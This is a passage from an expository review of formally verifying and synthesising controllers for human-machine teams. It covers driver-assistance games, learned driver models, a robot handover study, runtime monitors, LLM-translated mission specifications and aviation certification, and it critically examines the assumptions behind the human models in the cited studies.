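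In their example, the predicted chance of failure was 99%, and the main reason given was that the patient was "disobedient". "Disobedient" is one of the model's three settings for free will, and the modeller's choice of setting determines how likely the patient is to refuse an instruction to walk. The explanation may correctly describe why the model predicts failure, but if the robot showed it to hospital staff, they could easily take it as a fact about the patient.

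## Can the machine be designed to stay safe whatever the human does?

How often a patient ignores an instruction matters less if the robot is safe either way. Engineers can try to build such a robot through synthesis, in which they write down the requirement and a program computes a controller that satisfies it, rather than designing a controller and then checking it.

### Safety as a game

Synthesis treats the team as a game between two players. The machine chooses its actions, and the other player chooses everything the machine can't control, including what the human does. A *winning strategy* is a rule for choosing the machine's actions so that no harm occurs, whatever permitted moves the other player makes. The realisability check on the dressing robot's requirements tested whether such a strategy exists, and synthesis also produces one if it does.

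In an invented example, a car is catching up with a slower one. The gap is one to four car lengths, and the closing speed is zero to three lengths per step, which makes 16 states. At each step, the driver raises the closing speed by one, keeps it or lowers it by one. The automation then accepts this choice or brakes instead, which lowers the closing speed by one. Finally, the gap shrinks by the new closing speed, and the cars collide if no gap is left.

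The program starts with the set *W*₀ of all 16 states and shrinks it in rounds:

*W*ₖ₊₁ = the states in *W*ₖ where, for every choice by the driver, the automation has a response that leads back into *W*ₖ

When a round removes nothing, the program has reached a fixed point. The automation can avoid a collision forever from any state that remains.

| Closing speed | Gap 1 | Gap 2 | Gap 3 | Gap 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
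| 0 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 2 | Removed in round 1 | Safe | Safe | Safe |
| 3 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 1 | Removed in round 2 | Safe |

With a gap of three and a closing speed of three, braking leads to a gap of one and a closing speed of two. That isn't a collision, so the first round keeps the starting state. But the first round removes the state that braking leads to, because a collision is unavoidable from there, so the second round removes the starting state too.

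The table also shows when the automation has to intervene. With a gap of four and a closing speed of one, the driver may speed up, because the resulting state is still safe. With a gap of three, the same choice would lead to a state the program has removed, so the automation must brake.

### Why the human model comes back

The automation wins from 12 of the 16 states without any assumption about the driver, but only because it can brake in the driver's place. The result changes if it has less authority:

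| What the automation can do | What the driver may do | Safe states |
|---|---|---|
| Brake instead of the driver | Anything | 12 |
| Add its braking to the driver's choice | Anything | 4 |
| Add its braking to the driver's choice | Anything except speed up while the automation brakes | 12 |
| Warn the driver | Anything | 0 |
| Warn the driver | Always slows down when warned | 12 |

In the second row, a driver who keeps speeding up cancels the braking, so only the states with a closing speed of zero are safe. Few real drivers would keep speeding up until they crashed, but an analysis with an unrestricted driver has to allow for it. To get a useful result from automation with limited authority, the analyst has to rule out such behaviour, so the proof again depends on a model of the human.

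Even a machine with full authority may not be able to stay safe if other road users are unrestricted. *Synthesis for Human-in-the-Loop Control Systems* (Li, Sadigh and colleagues, 2014) describes an autonomous car that must keep the car ahead in view. A third car can block both its view and its path within two steps, whatever the autonomous car does. When no winning strategy exists, the same kind of computation gives a *counterstrategy*, a plan by which the other player can always force a failure.

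They solve this by handing control to the driver. They compute a controller that drives by itself where it can and warns the driver at least *T* steps before a possible failure, where *T* is the driver's response time. The controller must still drive correctly for *T* − 1 steps after the warning. It should also warn as rarely as possible, because a driver who has to take over constantly gains little from the automation.

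The guarantee ends when the driver takes over. Li and colleagues assume that the driver does so in time, and safety after that depends on how well the driver drives. The analyst also supplies *T*, and if real drivers take longer than *T*, the car can crash even though the controller meets its specification.

### A driver learned from a simulation

An analyst can write a human model by hand or learn one. *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, a November 2025 paper by Hajnorouzi, Rakow and Fränzle, presents a model learned from a driver simulated in ACT-R. The driver follows another car on a single-lane road and chooses an acceleration based on the time headway, which is the gap between the cars divided by the driver's own speed.

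An algorithm called L* turns this simulation into a finite-state machine:

1. Give the simulated driver sequences of inputs and record the responses. Here the inputs are four levels of headway.
2. Treat two sequences as leading to the same state if the driver responds identically to everything tried afterwards.
3. Build a machine from these states and compare it with the simulation on random sequences.
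4. If they differ, add the sequence that exposed the difference and repeat.

The learned driver had 13 states and 52 transitions, one for each combination of state and headway level. Random testing can miss differences, and the researchers note that a finite machine can only approximate ACT-R.

They combined this driver with models of the two cars, sensor errors and a controller with three modes. In nominal mode, the controller accepts the driver's acceleration. In advisory mode, it prompts the driver to look at the headway again. In intervention mode, it overrides the driver and brakes. The model checker Uppaal then computed a strategy for choosing between the modes, with this requirement:

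A[¬(follower reaches the lead car) W (follower reaches the destination)]

W is a weaker form of "until" that doesn't require the second event to happen. A car that stopped on the road forever would satisfy the formula, so the researchers also required that it be possible to reach the destination.

In an excerpt from a simulation, the controller brakes when the driver chooses to accelerate at a dangerously short headway. Nominal mode is supposed to leave the driver's choice unchanged, but in two nominal-mode rows of the excerpt, the driver chooses accelerations of −2 and 0 while the car accelerates at 1. The chosen and actual accelerations may come from different moments in the simulation.

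The larger limitation is that the learned driver model always responds the same way to the same sequence of inputs. The lead car also follows a preset speed profile. The strategy therefore has to cope with sensor errors but hardly any human variation, even though varied human behaviour was the reason for treating the problem as a game. The researchers suggest learning probabilistic or nondeterministic models to capture more of this variation.

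They also propose using synthesis to compare levels of automation, each defined as a set of actions the machine controls. If no winning strategy exists, the designer would add an action, such as braking as well as warning, and try again. This would show how much authority the machine needs, as in the table above. So far they have synthesised only the three-mode design, so they have no comparison to report. They also have not yet applied their proposed loop for correcting the learned model with counterexamples.

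Another way is to learn the human model from people's own commands. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) describes a method that records how a person steers in a simulation and infers the person's strategy. A synthesis algorithm then repairs this strategy to meet the specification, and the machine blends its own commands with the person's. The examples are a wheelchair that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle and a drone that must survey several regions while avoiding enemies. This human model is based more directly on the person's behavior than one built from a cognitive architecture, but a person who steers differently in a real wheelchair than in the simulation may need a different repair.

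### An average operator or the worst one?

*Controller Synthesis for Autonomous Systems Interacting With Human Operators* (Feng, Wiltsche and colleagues, 2015) plans routes for a surveillance drone whose operator shares control. The drone mostly pilots itself between six waypoints. The operator steers the camera, decides how many times to circle each waypoint and, at three checkpoints, chooses which road to follow next. Possible goals include covering the road network with as little fuel as possible and avoiding restricted zones.

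In one version of the model, the operator's choices have probabilities, and synthesis finds the route with the best average result. In the other, some of the operator's choices have no probabilities, and synthesis finds the route that does best if the operator makes the worst of those choices. The two versions can lead to different routes. Suppose a route through a checkpoint uses 10 units of fuel if the operator picks the short road and 30 if the operator picks the long one, while a route that avoids the checkpoint always uses 15. If the operator picks the short road 90% of the time, the checkpoint route uses 12 units on average and is the better choice. If the operator's choice has no probabilities, the drone must plan for the long road, so it should avoid the checkpoint.

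Planning for the worst case is a sensible way to prevent harm, but it can waste fuel. It also treats the operator's authority as a hazard, although people sometimes change a plan because they have information the machine lacks. Feng and colleagues leave some choices without probabilities partly because an operator may redirect the drone to deal with something nobody foresaw.

Feng and colleagues modelled a hypothetical operator, using general findings about proficiency, workload and fatigue. In one of the studies behind these findings, people watching for infrequent signals began to respond less often after as little as three minutes. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) repeats their example and represents the operator's accuracy in steering the camera with probabilities that depend on the same three factors. General findings can show whether fatigue should raise or lower a probability,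 but not what the probability is for a particular operator. Feng and colleagues suggest estimating it from training records, which could even allow a different plan for each operator.

Eiras, Lahijanian and Kwiatkowska (2019), in *Correct-by-Construction Advanced Driver Assistance Systems based on a Cognitive Architecture*, design a driver assistant around an ACT-R driver on a two-lane highway. The assistant can suggest changing lane, staying in lane or slowing down, and it can make limited corrections to the steering and acceleration. If the driver would have changed lane anyway with probability *p*, and responds to suggestions with probability γ, then after a suggestion to change lane the driver does so with probability

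γ + (1 − γ)*p*

For example, if *p* is 0.2 and γ is 0.5, the suggestion raises the probability to 0.6.

In one scenario, the driver is travelling at 25 metres per second, 50 metres behind a car travelling at 15. Without help, the modelled driver crashes with probability 0.489, and the assistant's best strategy reduces this to 0.242. The assistant also lowers the typical crash probability across 100 randomly chosen scenarios.

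The assisted driver still crashes about a quarter of the time in the model, although Eiras and colleagues call the system "correct-by-construction" in their title. The phrase means that no other strategy using the same actions does better in the model. Without the assistant, the modelled driver crashes nearly half the time. This seems unlikely for real drivers, who would have five seconds before hitting the slower car if neither car changed speed. Eiras and colleagues leave checking the model against driver data to future work. Until someone does, the result is better evidence that the method works than that the assistant would prevent half of such crashes.

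### Checks while the team is working

A strategy computed in advance depends on assumptions that may turn out to be false in use. A *runtime monitor* checks the situation as it develops and triggers a response when a limit is close or has been crossed. In the car example, the monitor would look up the current gap and closing speed and block any choice that leads to an unsafe state.

Rafiq, Vázquez and colleagues (2025), in *Symbolic Runtime Verification and Adaptive Decision-Making for Robot-Assisted Dressing*, propose a monitor that also estimates what is likely to happen next. It covers one hazard, a garment that snags on the user. Its ten-state Markov model includes stages such as a potential snag, asking the user for help, the robot freeing the garment by itself, and giving up. Running a model checker during dressing could be too slow, so they use one beforehand to derive formulas for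 the important probabilities. During dressing, the robot only inserts its latest estimates into the formulas. If a risk exceeds its limit, the robot slows down, moves more gently or stops.

The estimates change with experience. Let *p*₀ be the initial estimate of a probability, *c* the weight given to it, *k* the number of observations so far and *m* their average, with recent observations counting more. The new estimate is

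(*c* × *p*₀ + *k* × *m*) / (*c* + *k*)

Suppose the robot initially assumes that users can free a snag 80% of the time, with *c* = 10. After five failures in a row, its estimate drops to 53%. The robot can therefore adapt to a user who struggles, but its estimate still depends mostly on the initial assumption during the first few attempts, when a new user may be most at risk.

Rafiq and colleagues evaluated the formulas over ranges of parameter values, not during live dressing. One of their requirements is that dressing succeed with a probability above 90%, with no time limit. In their model, a robot that gives up goes home and tries again, so as long as success is possible, it eventually succeeds with probability 1, however many attempts fail. They also have a version with a time limit, but use it only in simulation.

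The formula for undetected snags has a different problem. Rafiq and colleagues describe the risk as greatest when the robot is likely to keep monitoring a potential snag without acting. But if the robot notices 90% of potential snags, raising its chance of continuing to monitor from 0 to 10% lowers the formula's result from 52% to 9%, because the model counts any probability left over after monitoring and acting as an undetected snag. A monitor using this formula could therefore become less cautious in situations where its designers wanted the opposite.

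### Who can override whom

The dressing robot also has simpler protections that don't use these estimates. If the force on the garment is too high, the robot asks for help, tries to free the garment or stops. In *Hybrid Control Strategies for Safe and Adaptive Robot-Assisted Dressing*, the user can also tell the robot to slow down or abort, so either the robot or the user can end the task alone. Unlike the monitor, these protections have been tested in physical trials, with simulated snags and reports of discomfort.

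Letting either partner stop works well when stopping is safe. A dressing robot can usually stop, although the user's arm may still be caught in a sleeve. A car that brakes hard may be hit from behind, and an aircraft in flight can't stop at all. In the invented car example, braking is always safe only because the model includes no car behind. If it included one, the same computation might show that neither partner should always have the final decision.

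When the machine can override the human, as with the alarm machine that shuts itself down, the proof depends on the equipment instead of the person. For the car, the proof assumes that the sensor measures the gap correctly and the brakes work. A false reading could make the automation brake on an empty road, and a driver who couldn't cancel the braking would be worse off than one without the automation. Engineers can test sensors and brakes much more thoroughly than human attention, which is a good reason to prefer assumptions about equipment where a safe override exists.

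### When a language model writes the specification

Synthesis requires a formal goal, but most operators don't write temporal logic. In *Reachability-based Temporal Logic Verification for Reliable LLM-guided Human-Autonomy Teaming*, Choi, Pant and colleagues (2026) use a language model to translate the operator's instructions into signal temporal logic, which can express time limits and quantities such as position. For example, F[0,30] goal means the vehicle reaches the goal within 30 seconds.

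Before route planning begins, a filter checks whether the vehicle can carry out the mission. It splits the formula into parts and uses *reachability analysis* on each one. For a goal area, it works backwards to find every position and speed from which the vehicle could reach it in time, despite any disturbance the model allows. This is another game, with disturbances such as wind in place of the driver. If the vehicle's starting state is outside the set for any part, the filter rejects the mission, and the language model tells the operator which part is impossible.

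In one test, an autonomous school bus had to visit three places within 30 minutes, starting at 8:30. It could reach one of them only through a school zone that was closed until 9:00, so the mission was impossible. ChatGPT-4o called it feasible, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 called it challenging but potentially feasible. The filter rejected all three models' translations. These models were released between May 2024 and April 2025, and much stronger ones have since replaced them. One mission is also too few to estimate how often a model makes such mistakes.

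The filter can reject missions that are possible. Suppose the operator says not to enter area *t* before reaching goal *g*. The correct formula is ¬*t* U *g*, but the filter can split it into two simpler requirements:

G ¬*t* ∧ F *g*

These forbid the vehicle from entering *t* even after it has reached *g*. If a second goal lies beyond *t*, the vehicle could complete the original mission by visiting *g* first and then crossing *t*, but the filter would reject that route. Choi and colleagues call this kind of splitting conservative, because any route that satisfies the parts also satisfies the original mission.

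The filter can also accept impossible missions, because it checks each part separately. For example, a drone may be able to reach a goal to the east or one to the west within ten minutes, but not both. The filter would still accept a mission that requires both. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote and plan to fix it. This should do little harm, because the route planner handles all the parts together and would find no route. But the operator would not get the explanation that the filter is meant to provide. Checking the dressing requirements one category at a time had the same weakness.

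In one test, splitting cut the time to plan a 30-second mission from 286 seconds to 41. In another, splitting that left the meaning unchanged cut planning time from 54 seconds to 24, and the conservative kinds were slightly slower. Conservative splitting may therefore be worth using mainly because it gives the operator a more specific explanation.

Even a perfect feasibility check would not show that the formula means what the operator intended. The instructions for the school bus included returning to the start after the mission. ChatGPT-4o and Claude both translated this as F[0,60] start, which requires the bus to be at the start at some point during the mission's 60 time steps. The bus begins there, so it satisfies the requirement before it moves. Llama 4's translation required the bus to visit the three places in a fixed order, although the instructions did not specify an order.

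The filter is more likely to catch a restriction that the language model adds by mistake than one it leaves out. An extra restriction makes the mission harder, so the filter may reject the mission, which the operator will notice. If the model instead leaves out an instruction to stay away from a playground, the mission becomes easier, and the filter may accept it because the vehicle has a feasible route across the playground.

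One remedy would be to read the mission back to the operator for approval, as pilots read back instructions to air traffic controllers. The program that translates the formula into English should not have access to the original instruction. Otherwise it might repeat what the operator said instead of what the formula requires, and the operator would approve a mission that the vehicle won't carry out.

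## Do the human models behave like real people?

Every proof so far depends on a description of what people might do, even if it is only a list of the actions available to them. One objection is that people vary too much for any such description to be right. Two drivers can respond differently to the same warning, tiredness can change how either responds, and both change their habits as they get used to the car.

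A human model can be useful without capturing all of this. Rushby's modelled pilot had a single belief, and that was enough to reproduce an autopilot surprise that a real crew had experienced. But a model needs to be right about the behaviour that determines whether the requirement holds. Researchers can test that by comparing the model's predictions with what people do.

### A robot that hands over a table leg

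In *A Corroborative Approach to Verification and Validation of Human–Robot Teams*, Webster, Western and colleagues (2016) made such a comparison for BERT 2, a humanoid robot that helps a person assemble a table. The robot picks up an object, holds it out and announces it is ready. The person says they are ready too, looks at the object and pulls gently. The robot then checks the person's gaze, the pressure on its fingers and the location of the person's hand, and should let go only if all three are right.

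Researchers studied a handover between a robot and a person in three ways. They modelled it in PRISM, a probabilistic model checker, ran the robot's real control code in a simulator with a simulated head and hand, and tested the physical robot with volunteers. If the results differ, there is a mistake in one of the models, in how a requirement was formalised, or in a tool. The researchers call this approach corroborative verification and validation.

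The PRISM model had nine modules. Four described the person (decisions, gaze, pressure and hand location), four described the robot (decisions and three sensors), and one kept time. Webster and colleagues set the chance that the person gets bored or distracted to zero and had the modelled person always look, pull and reach correctly. They had no data on the sensors, so they guessed that each was right 95% of the time.

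The target success rate was 95% for a factory and 60% for a research laboratory. The first model predicted 99.9995% because the modelled robot kept taking new readings until all three sensors approved or 100 seconds had passed. If the sensors err independently, all three are right in about 86% of rounds (0.95³), and six failed rounds in a row happen less than once in 100,000 handovers.

The simulator gave 80% because the simulated robot sometimes dropped the object, which the PRISM model didn't allow for. When the researchers had the real robot grasp and carry the object 100 times, it dropped it three times, far fewer than the 20 the simulator's result implied.

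Ten volunteers then did ten handovers each, and 88 of the 100 succeeded. The robot lost its grip in two of the failures, didn't register the person's pull in seven, and misjudged the location of the hand in three. Webster and colleagues used these results to correct the simulator, which then gave 87.8% over 500 runs. They also corrected the PRISM model step by step:

| Version of the PRISM model | Predicted success |
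|---|---|
| Guessed sensor accuracy, repeated readings | 99.9995% |
| Sensor error rates from the trials | 99.9995% |
| Only one reading from each sensor per handover | 90.0% |
| Robot loses its grip in 2% of handovers | 88.2% |
| Control software crashes in 0.2% of handovers | 88.0% |

Replacing the guessed accuracies with measured ones made almost no difference. The large error came from treating the readings as independent. Someone who pulls too gently for one reading will probably pull too gently for the next, so repeated readings help much less than they do in the model. The same problem arose with the two missed alarms in the earlier example.

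### What the agreement is worth

The three methods ended up within 0.2 percentage points of each other, but this is weaker evidence than it looks. The final PRISM result is the product of four numbers:

(1 − 0.071) × (1 − 0.031) × (1 − 0.02) × (1 − 0.002) ≈ 0.880

The first three come from the same 100 trials that the model was meant to match, so it was almost bound to agree with them. The simulator has the same weakness. For example, the researchers lowered the simulated person's minimum pull from 5 newtons to 1 by trial and error, until the simulated failure rate was close to the observed one. A much stronger test would be to predict the success rate for ten new volunteers before running their trials.

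The 88% is also uncertain. If the 100 trials were independent, the true rate could plausibly be from 80% to 93%, but only ten people took part, so the range should be wider. The result still supports the researchers' conclusion that the robot meets the laboratory target but not the factory one.

Webster and colleagues acknowledge that the trials alone would have given about the same success rate. The comparison was more useful for finding mistakes. It exposed the missing grip failures and the error about repeated readings. The 500 simulated runs also revealed a crash in the robot's control software that did not occur with the volunteers. A crash that happens on average once in 500 handovers has an 82% chance of not appearing in 100 handovers.

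The researchers attribute all seven pressure failures to volunteers pulling more gently than in other trials. Yet in the corrected PRISM model, the person still always pulls correctly, and the sensor now misses 7.1% of pulls. The model therefore represents a variation in human behaviour as a fault in the robot. The 7.1% figure fits these volunteers, but it would probably be wrong for people with weaker hands.

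The trials couldn't test the assumption that the person never gets distracted, because the researchers told the volunteers to try to succeed and had them practise until they managed three handovers in a row. Seven of the ten failed at least once while practising, so the 88% doesn't apply to people using the robot for the first time. Eight of the ten had experience in robotics. The researchers found no significant effect of experience, but with so few people they could only have detected a large one.

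### The requirement that nobody tested

Webster and colleagues checked seven other requirements without trying to make the methods agree. The table shows how often each requirement held when it applied.

| Requirement | Trials with people | Simulation | PRISM model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Don't hand over if the person isn't ready | Never arose | 53 of 53 | Always holds |
| Hand over if the person is ready | 88 of 98 | 446 of 446 | 88.0% |
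| Decide within a time limit | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | Not stated |
| Always release, refuse or time out | 93 of 93 | 499 of 500 | 99.8% |
| Don't close the hand when the person is too close | 25 of 25 | 500 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Start at restricted speed | 78 of 98 | 437 of 500 | Not modelled |
| Move slowly within 10 cm of the person | 90 of 90 | Never arose | Not modelled |

The robot broke the rule about starting speed in 20 of 98 trials. (The paper's text gives 78 violations, but its table lists 78 passes, which fits the simulation much better.) The PRISM model could not have found this problem because it doesn't represent speed.

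In the last row, the simulated person never came within 10 centimetres of the robot, while the real volunteers often did. The simulated person was therefore unrealistic in a way that mattered for safety, but anyone who looked only for failures would have missed this in the 500 successful runs.

The first row is the most worrying. In the PRISM model, the robot never hands the object to someone who isn't ready. But Webster and colleagues set the sensors' rate of false approvals to zero because they saw none in the trials, where none could have occurred because every volunteer was ready every time. The modelled person also always behaves correctly, so the model never tests whether the robot would refuse someone who looked away. With Webster and colleagues' initial guess of a 5% error rate, a person who held the object properly while looking elsewhere would get all three sensor approvals in about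 4.5% of rounds.

### Operators who are too busy to check

The modelled person in the handover had only one thing to do. In the Penn State simulation of drone deliveries, the agents also had to monitor each other while doing their own work. According to Neogi and colleagues, the simulation created a monitoring task whenever one agent had authority and another had responsibility. The researchers compared basic, full and extended monitoring, and counted detections and false alarms.

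No form of monitoring detected the degraded battery perfectly. Accuracy varied significantly with who held which information, when the check took place, and whether the standard of comparison was an operational objective or an idealised model of the process. For instance, a battery that drains faster than it should may still hold enough charge for the next flight. All monitoring added to the agents' workload and the information they had to exchange.

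An operator who makes no errors can still run out of time. Suppose a battery check takes two minutes and a drone leaves five minutes after it lands. The operator can check one or two drones in time, but if three land together, the checks take six minutes and the third drone leaves before its check is finished. We can predict this failure from the schedule alone.

This partly answers the objection about variability. Some of what looks like unpredictable human behaviour follows from workload and access to information, which analysts can model. Neogi and colleagues make a similar point about the common belief that people are bad at monitoring. People often cite Paul Fitts's 1951 report for this belief, but it concluded only that people are poor *passive* monitors, so a better design might improve their performance. However, Penn State's agents were simulated, so the results show that monitoring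 can fail this way but not how often real operators would miss a bad battery.

### Pilots who do better than the procedure

Most human models also leave out the rescues mentioned earlier, in which pilots handled malfunctions that no procedure covered.

Neogi and colleagues take their figures for these rescues from the FAA's 2013 *OUFPMS Report*, in which a working group studied how crews use the systems that manage an aircraft's flight path. The group reviewed only 20 major incidents. Of these, 55%, or 11 incidents, involved a malfunction, and just over 45% of those 11, which would be five, had no procedure. The group warns that its statistics don't represent how often such events happen. They also can't show how often pilots succeed, because an event that ended badly enough would have been counted as an accident instead.

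The individual cases are more convincing than the percentages. In 2005, a software fault on a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 let the flight computers use data from an accelerometer already known to be faulty, and the crew's documents gave no specific guidance for the upset that followed. In 2008, in an unprecedented failure, both engines of a British Airways 777 lost thrust shortly before landing at Heathrow. The crew kept the wings level and the aircraft under control until it hit the ground. A model that allows only trained procedures would have no next step for either crew.

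Pilots also improvise on ordinary flights. Trained observers who watched 9,155 flights found that only one in ten followed the plan originally entered into the flight management system, and that malfunctions were a threat in 20%. Airlines generally tell pilots to abandon an unstable approach, in which the aircraft's speed or path isn't settled before landing, but only 3% of the observed crews in that situation did. Another 87% landed safely within all the limits, and 10% landed safely but exceeded one, for example by touching down slightly long. Of the crews who abandoned the approach, 98% exceeded some limit while doing so.

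A model that assumes pilots follow the procedure would therefore be wrong about 97% of these approaches. Assuming compliance can be badly wrong even for highly trained people with an observer in the cockpit. An error model would include the landings but count them all as errors, even though almost all ended well. The procedure may still be a good one, since unstable approaches may cause a disproportionate share of rare accidents.

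According to the FAA group, crews who correctly followed the procedure of calling out and cross-checking mode changes could still become confused about the mode. The crews who avoided confusion anticipated what the automation would do, using more knowledge than the procedure required.

Leaving out this kind of skill can bias a comparison between designs. Removing one of the operator's controls leaves fewer possible behaviours, so it can't turn a successful proof of AG ¬harm into a failed one. A control that a pilot could misuse counts against a design, and its value in an emergency counts for nothing. Analysts can correct for this by adding a second requirement:

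AG (malfunction → EF safe)

This means that after any malfunction, some sequence of actions still leads to safety. Removing a control can violate this requirement. But meeting it shows only that such a sequence exists, and a real crew would still have to find it in time. Neogi and colleagues write that researchers have only recently begun to study systematically how people succeed, so there is little data for modelling it.

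### A prediction about hearing

Some human models make predictions that are much easier to test. When several medical alarms sound at once, one can mask another so nobody hears it. Bolton and colleagues developed a method that uses model checking to find combinations of alarms in which this can happen. The method depends on a model of human hearing. Bolton, Zheng and colleagues (2019) later tested that model experimentally in *An Experimental Validation of Masking in IEC 60601-1-8:2006-compliant Alarm Sounds*. They found that masking an alarm's primary harmonic, the most important of the tones that make up the sound, is enough to make the alarm indistinguishable. A method that looked only for alarms with every tone masked would therefore miss some dangerous combinations.

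Hearing is relatively easy to model because it doesn't depend on what a nurse intends or believes. The objection about variability is much stronger for choices, such as whether a nurse who hears the alarm leaves another patient to answer it. An analyst can infer almost nothing about that choice from good evidence about whether nurses hear the alarm.

Direct tests of formal human models against people seem to be uncommon. The ACT-R driver model that predicted a crash rate of nearly one in two has not yet been compared with driver data, and the people in the hospital-robot studies were mostly scripted or simulated. *Validation of a Formal Method for Human Error Rate Prediction*, described earlier, does aim to make such a test. More often, researchers compare one model with another, as in *Model Learning for Adjusting the Level of Automation in HCPS*, which leaves behavioural data from people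 to future work.

### Allowing more than people do

One reply to the objection is that a human model doesn't need to be accurate if it allows everything a real operator could do, as the unrestricted operator in the alarm example does.

In the handover, the analyst could let the person look away, let go or pull at any time. The robot's sensors and software alone would then determine whether it ever releases the object to someone who isn't ready. This is much better than assuming that the person always behaves perfectly. But the same model is useless for calculating the success rate, since a person who may do anything may also refuse to take the object. Allowing any human behavior therefore works only for requirements that the machine can meet without the person's help.

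Permissive models also produce false alarms. Webster and colleagues describe a standard remedy for software, called counterexample-guided abstraction refinement:

1. Replace a detailed model with a simpler one that permits more behaviour.
2. Search the simpler model for a violation.
3. Check whether the detailed model permits the same violation.
4. If it doesn't, refine the simpler model and search again.

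For software, a computer can do step 3 because the detailed model can be close to the program itself. No such model exists for a person, so somebody has to judge whether an operator would ever behave that way. If they wrongly decide that an operator wouldn't, the refinement removes a real danger from the analysis. Webster and colleagues see their approach as similar in spirit, but with more human judgement in place of the automatic check.

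Some robotics researchers do without a human model. *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* mentions methods that instead use feedback from people to adjust the robot's behaviour. These methods don't have to predict everything in advance, but the robot still has to receive the feedback and respond to it in time.

### How many trials would be enough?

Another response is to test the assumptions in a simulator. According to Neogi and colleagues, aviation specialists know that crews don't always react to a failure as designers expect, and may test pilots in a simulator when they can't rely on past experience. But the industry has no established document on how to validate such interactions or how much justification an assessment needs.

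Simulator trials are good at refuting an assumption. If a contract requires the pilot to answer an alert within five seconds and three pilots out of ten take longer, the contract is wrong and the proof doesn't apply. Confirming an assumption takes far more trials. If *n* independent trials produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence:

| Claim about the operator | Trials needed with no failures |
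|---|---|
| Fails less than once in 10 | About 30 |
| Fails less than once in 100 | About 300 |
| Fails less than once in 10,000 | About 30,000 |

Ten pilots doing 30 trials each represent pilots in general less well than 300 pilots would, for the same reason that ten volunteers were too few in the handover study. Pilots in a simulator may also be unusually alert because they expect something to go wrong. Trials can therefore give reasonable support to a claim such as "most pilots answer within five seconds", but not to the assumption in many proofs that "no pilot ever fails to answer".

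### Watching the assumptions in use

The third reply is to keep evaluating the system after it enters service. *Assessing Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems* (Chance, Abeywickrama and colleagues, 2023) argues for this because even agreement between several methods may not be enough for systems that work in very diverse settings.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) describes how to check a probabilistic model against observed behavior while the system runs. At each step, a monitor uses the model to predict what will happen next, then scores the prediction against what does happen. One option is the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors over all possible outcomes, so lower is better. The monitor also computes a range that, with high probability, contains the true average score at every moment of the run.

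To see what this would involve for a human model, suppose that a model predicts that pilots answer 90% of alerts. The prediction scores 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 when a pilot answers and 0.9² + 0.9² = 1.62 when a pilot doesn't. If the model is right, the average is

0.9 × 0.02 + 0.1 × 1.62 = 0.18

If pilots really answer only 70% of alerts, the average is 0.50. Based on the formula for the range in *Alignment Monitoring*, it would take roughly 200 alerts to show with 95% confidence that the average is above 0.18. An airline could collect that many across a fleet, but a single pilot may never see 200 alerts of the same kind, so the monitor would be slow to detect that one pilot had stopped answering.

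Henzinger and colleagues tested their monitors on standard benchmark models and small examples, not on people. They also assume the monitor can observe the system's full state. But a monitor can't observe a pilot's trust, workload or belief, so it could check only the visible consequences of a cognitive model, such as whether the pilot answers.

*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) points out that a model learned from a finite sample is almost certainly slightly wrong, so an alarm that only indicates a difference from the model carries no information. It proposes monitoring a robust model, which covers a range of possibilities. For example, the analyst might assume that pilots answer between 85% and 95% of alerts, prove safety for the whole range, and raise an alarm only when the evidence indicates a rate outside that range.

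Detecting a false assumption helps only if someone can still act on it. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026) recommends stating each assumption along with the signal that shows whether it holds, how often that signal updates, the threshold for a violation, the required response and its deadline, and who has the authority to resolve it. It also recommends watching for gradual changes, such as people intervening more often, which can reveal a shrinking safety margin before anything fails.

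Monitors can fail too, through stale information, wrong thresholds or so many alerts that people stop responding. *LeanSafeHRC* (2026) addresses part of this problem with a verified runtime safety monitor for human-robot collaboration. Verifying the monitor's program removes one source of error, but the chosen threshold may still be wrong for the people nearby. For that reason, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* also calls for local protection that keeps working when central monitoring fails. On a robot like BERT 2, this could be a limit on the arm's speed that applies from the moment the arm starts and doesn't depend on correctly predicting where the person will stand.

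## How much does a proof add to a safety case?

An engineer who has a proof and some evidence about the people it describes still has to convince somebody that the system is safe enough to use. In civil aviation, that is a regulator, such as the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) or the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). A new type of aircraft needs a type certificate, which the applicant gets by showing that the design complies with rules agreed with the regulator in advance.

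### Where the pilot enters the calculation

Two US rules for large aircraft matter most here. Section 25.1309 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations covers equipment failure. As Neogi and colleagues summarise it, the design must limit how often equipment enters a state that could lead to the loss of the aircraft, and must alert the crew so that they can respond. Section 25.1302 covers how the crew use the equipment. The equipment must behave in a "predictable and unambiguous" way, let the crew intervene and, as far as practicable, let a skilled crew manage the errors that arise in foreseeable use. EASA's *CS 25.1301 Function and installation* explains that the European counterpart to Section 25.1302 exists because applicants had little or no guidance on dealing with crew limitations and errors.

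Applicants usually show compliance by following two standards from SAE International, an engineering association: ARP4754B for developing aircraft systems and ARP4761A for assessing their safety. They start with a functional hazard assessment. For each way a function could fail, analysts describe how they expect the crew to respond and what the failure would do to the crew, the other occupants and the aircraft. They then place the failure in one of five classes, from "no safety effect" to "catastrophic". The class determines how rare the failure must be and how rigorously engineers must develop the equipment. A "major" failure is allowed roughly once in 100,000 flight hours, and a catastrophic one no more than about once in a billion. *Scoping, tailoring, and abstraction refinement in the hazard assessment process* (Graydon, Neogi and McCormick, 2024) lists the later steps, which include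 fault trees and a search for causes that could defeat several protections at once.

Analysts therefore make an assumption about the crew's response at the start, and the later steps depend on it. If they expect pilots to deal with a failure easily, they put it in a milder class, and the equipment involved does not have to be as reliable.

Formal methods come into certification only after engineers have divided the system's requirements between hardware, which follows the standard DO-254, and software, which follows DO-178C. Luckcuck and Farrell note that DO-178C has a supplement for formal methods, called DO-333. A proof that an automated copilot's program meets its requirements therefore has an obvious place in certification, but a proof about the whole team doesn't, because the human is neither hardware nor software.

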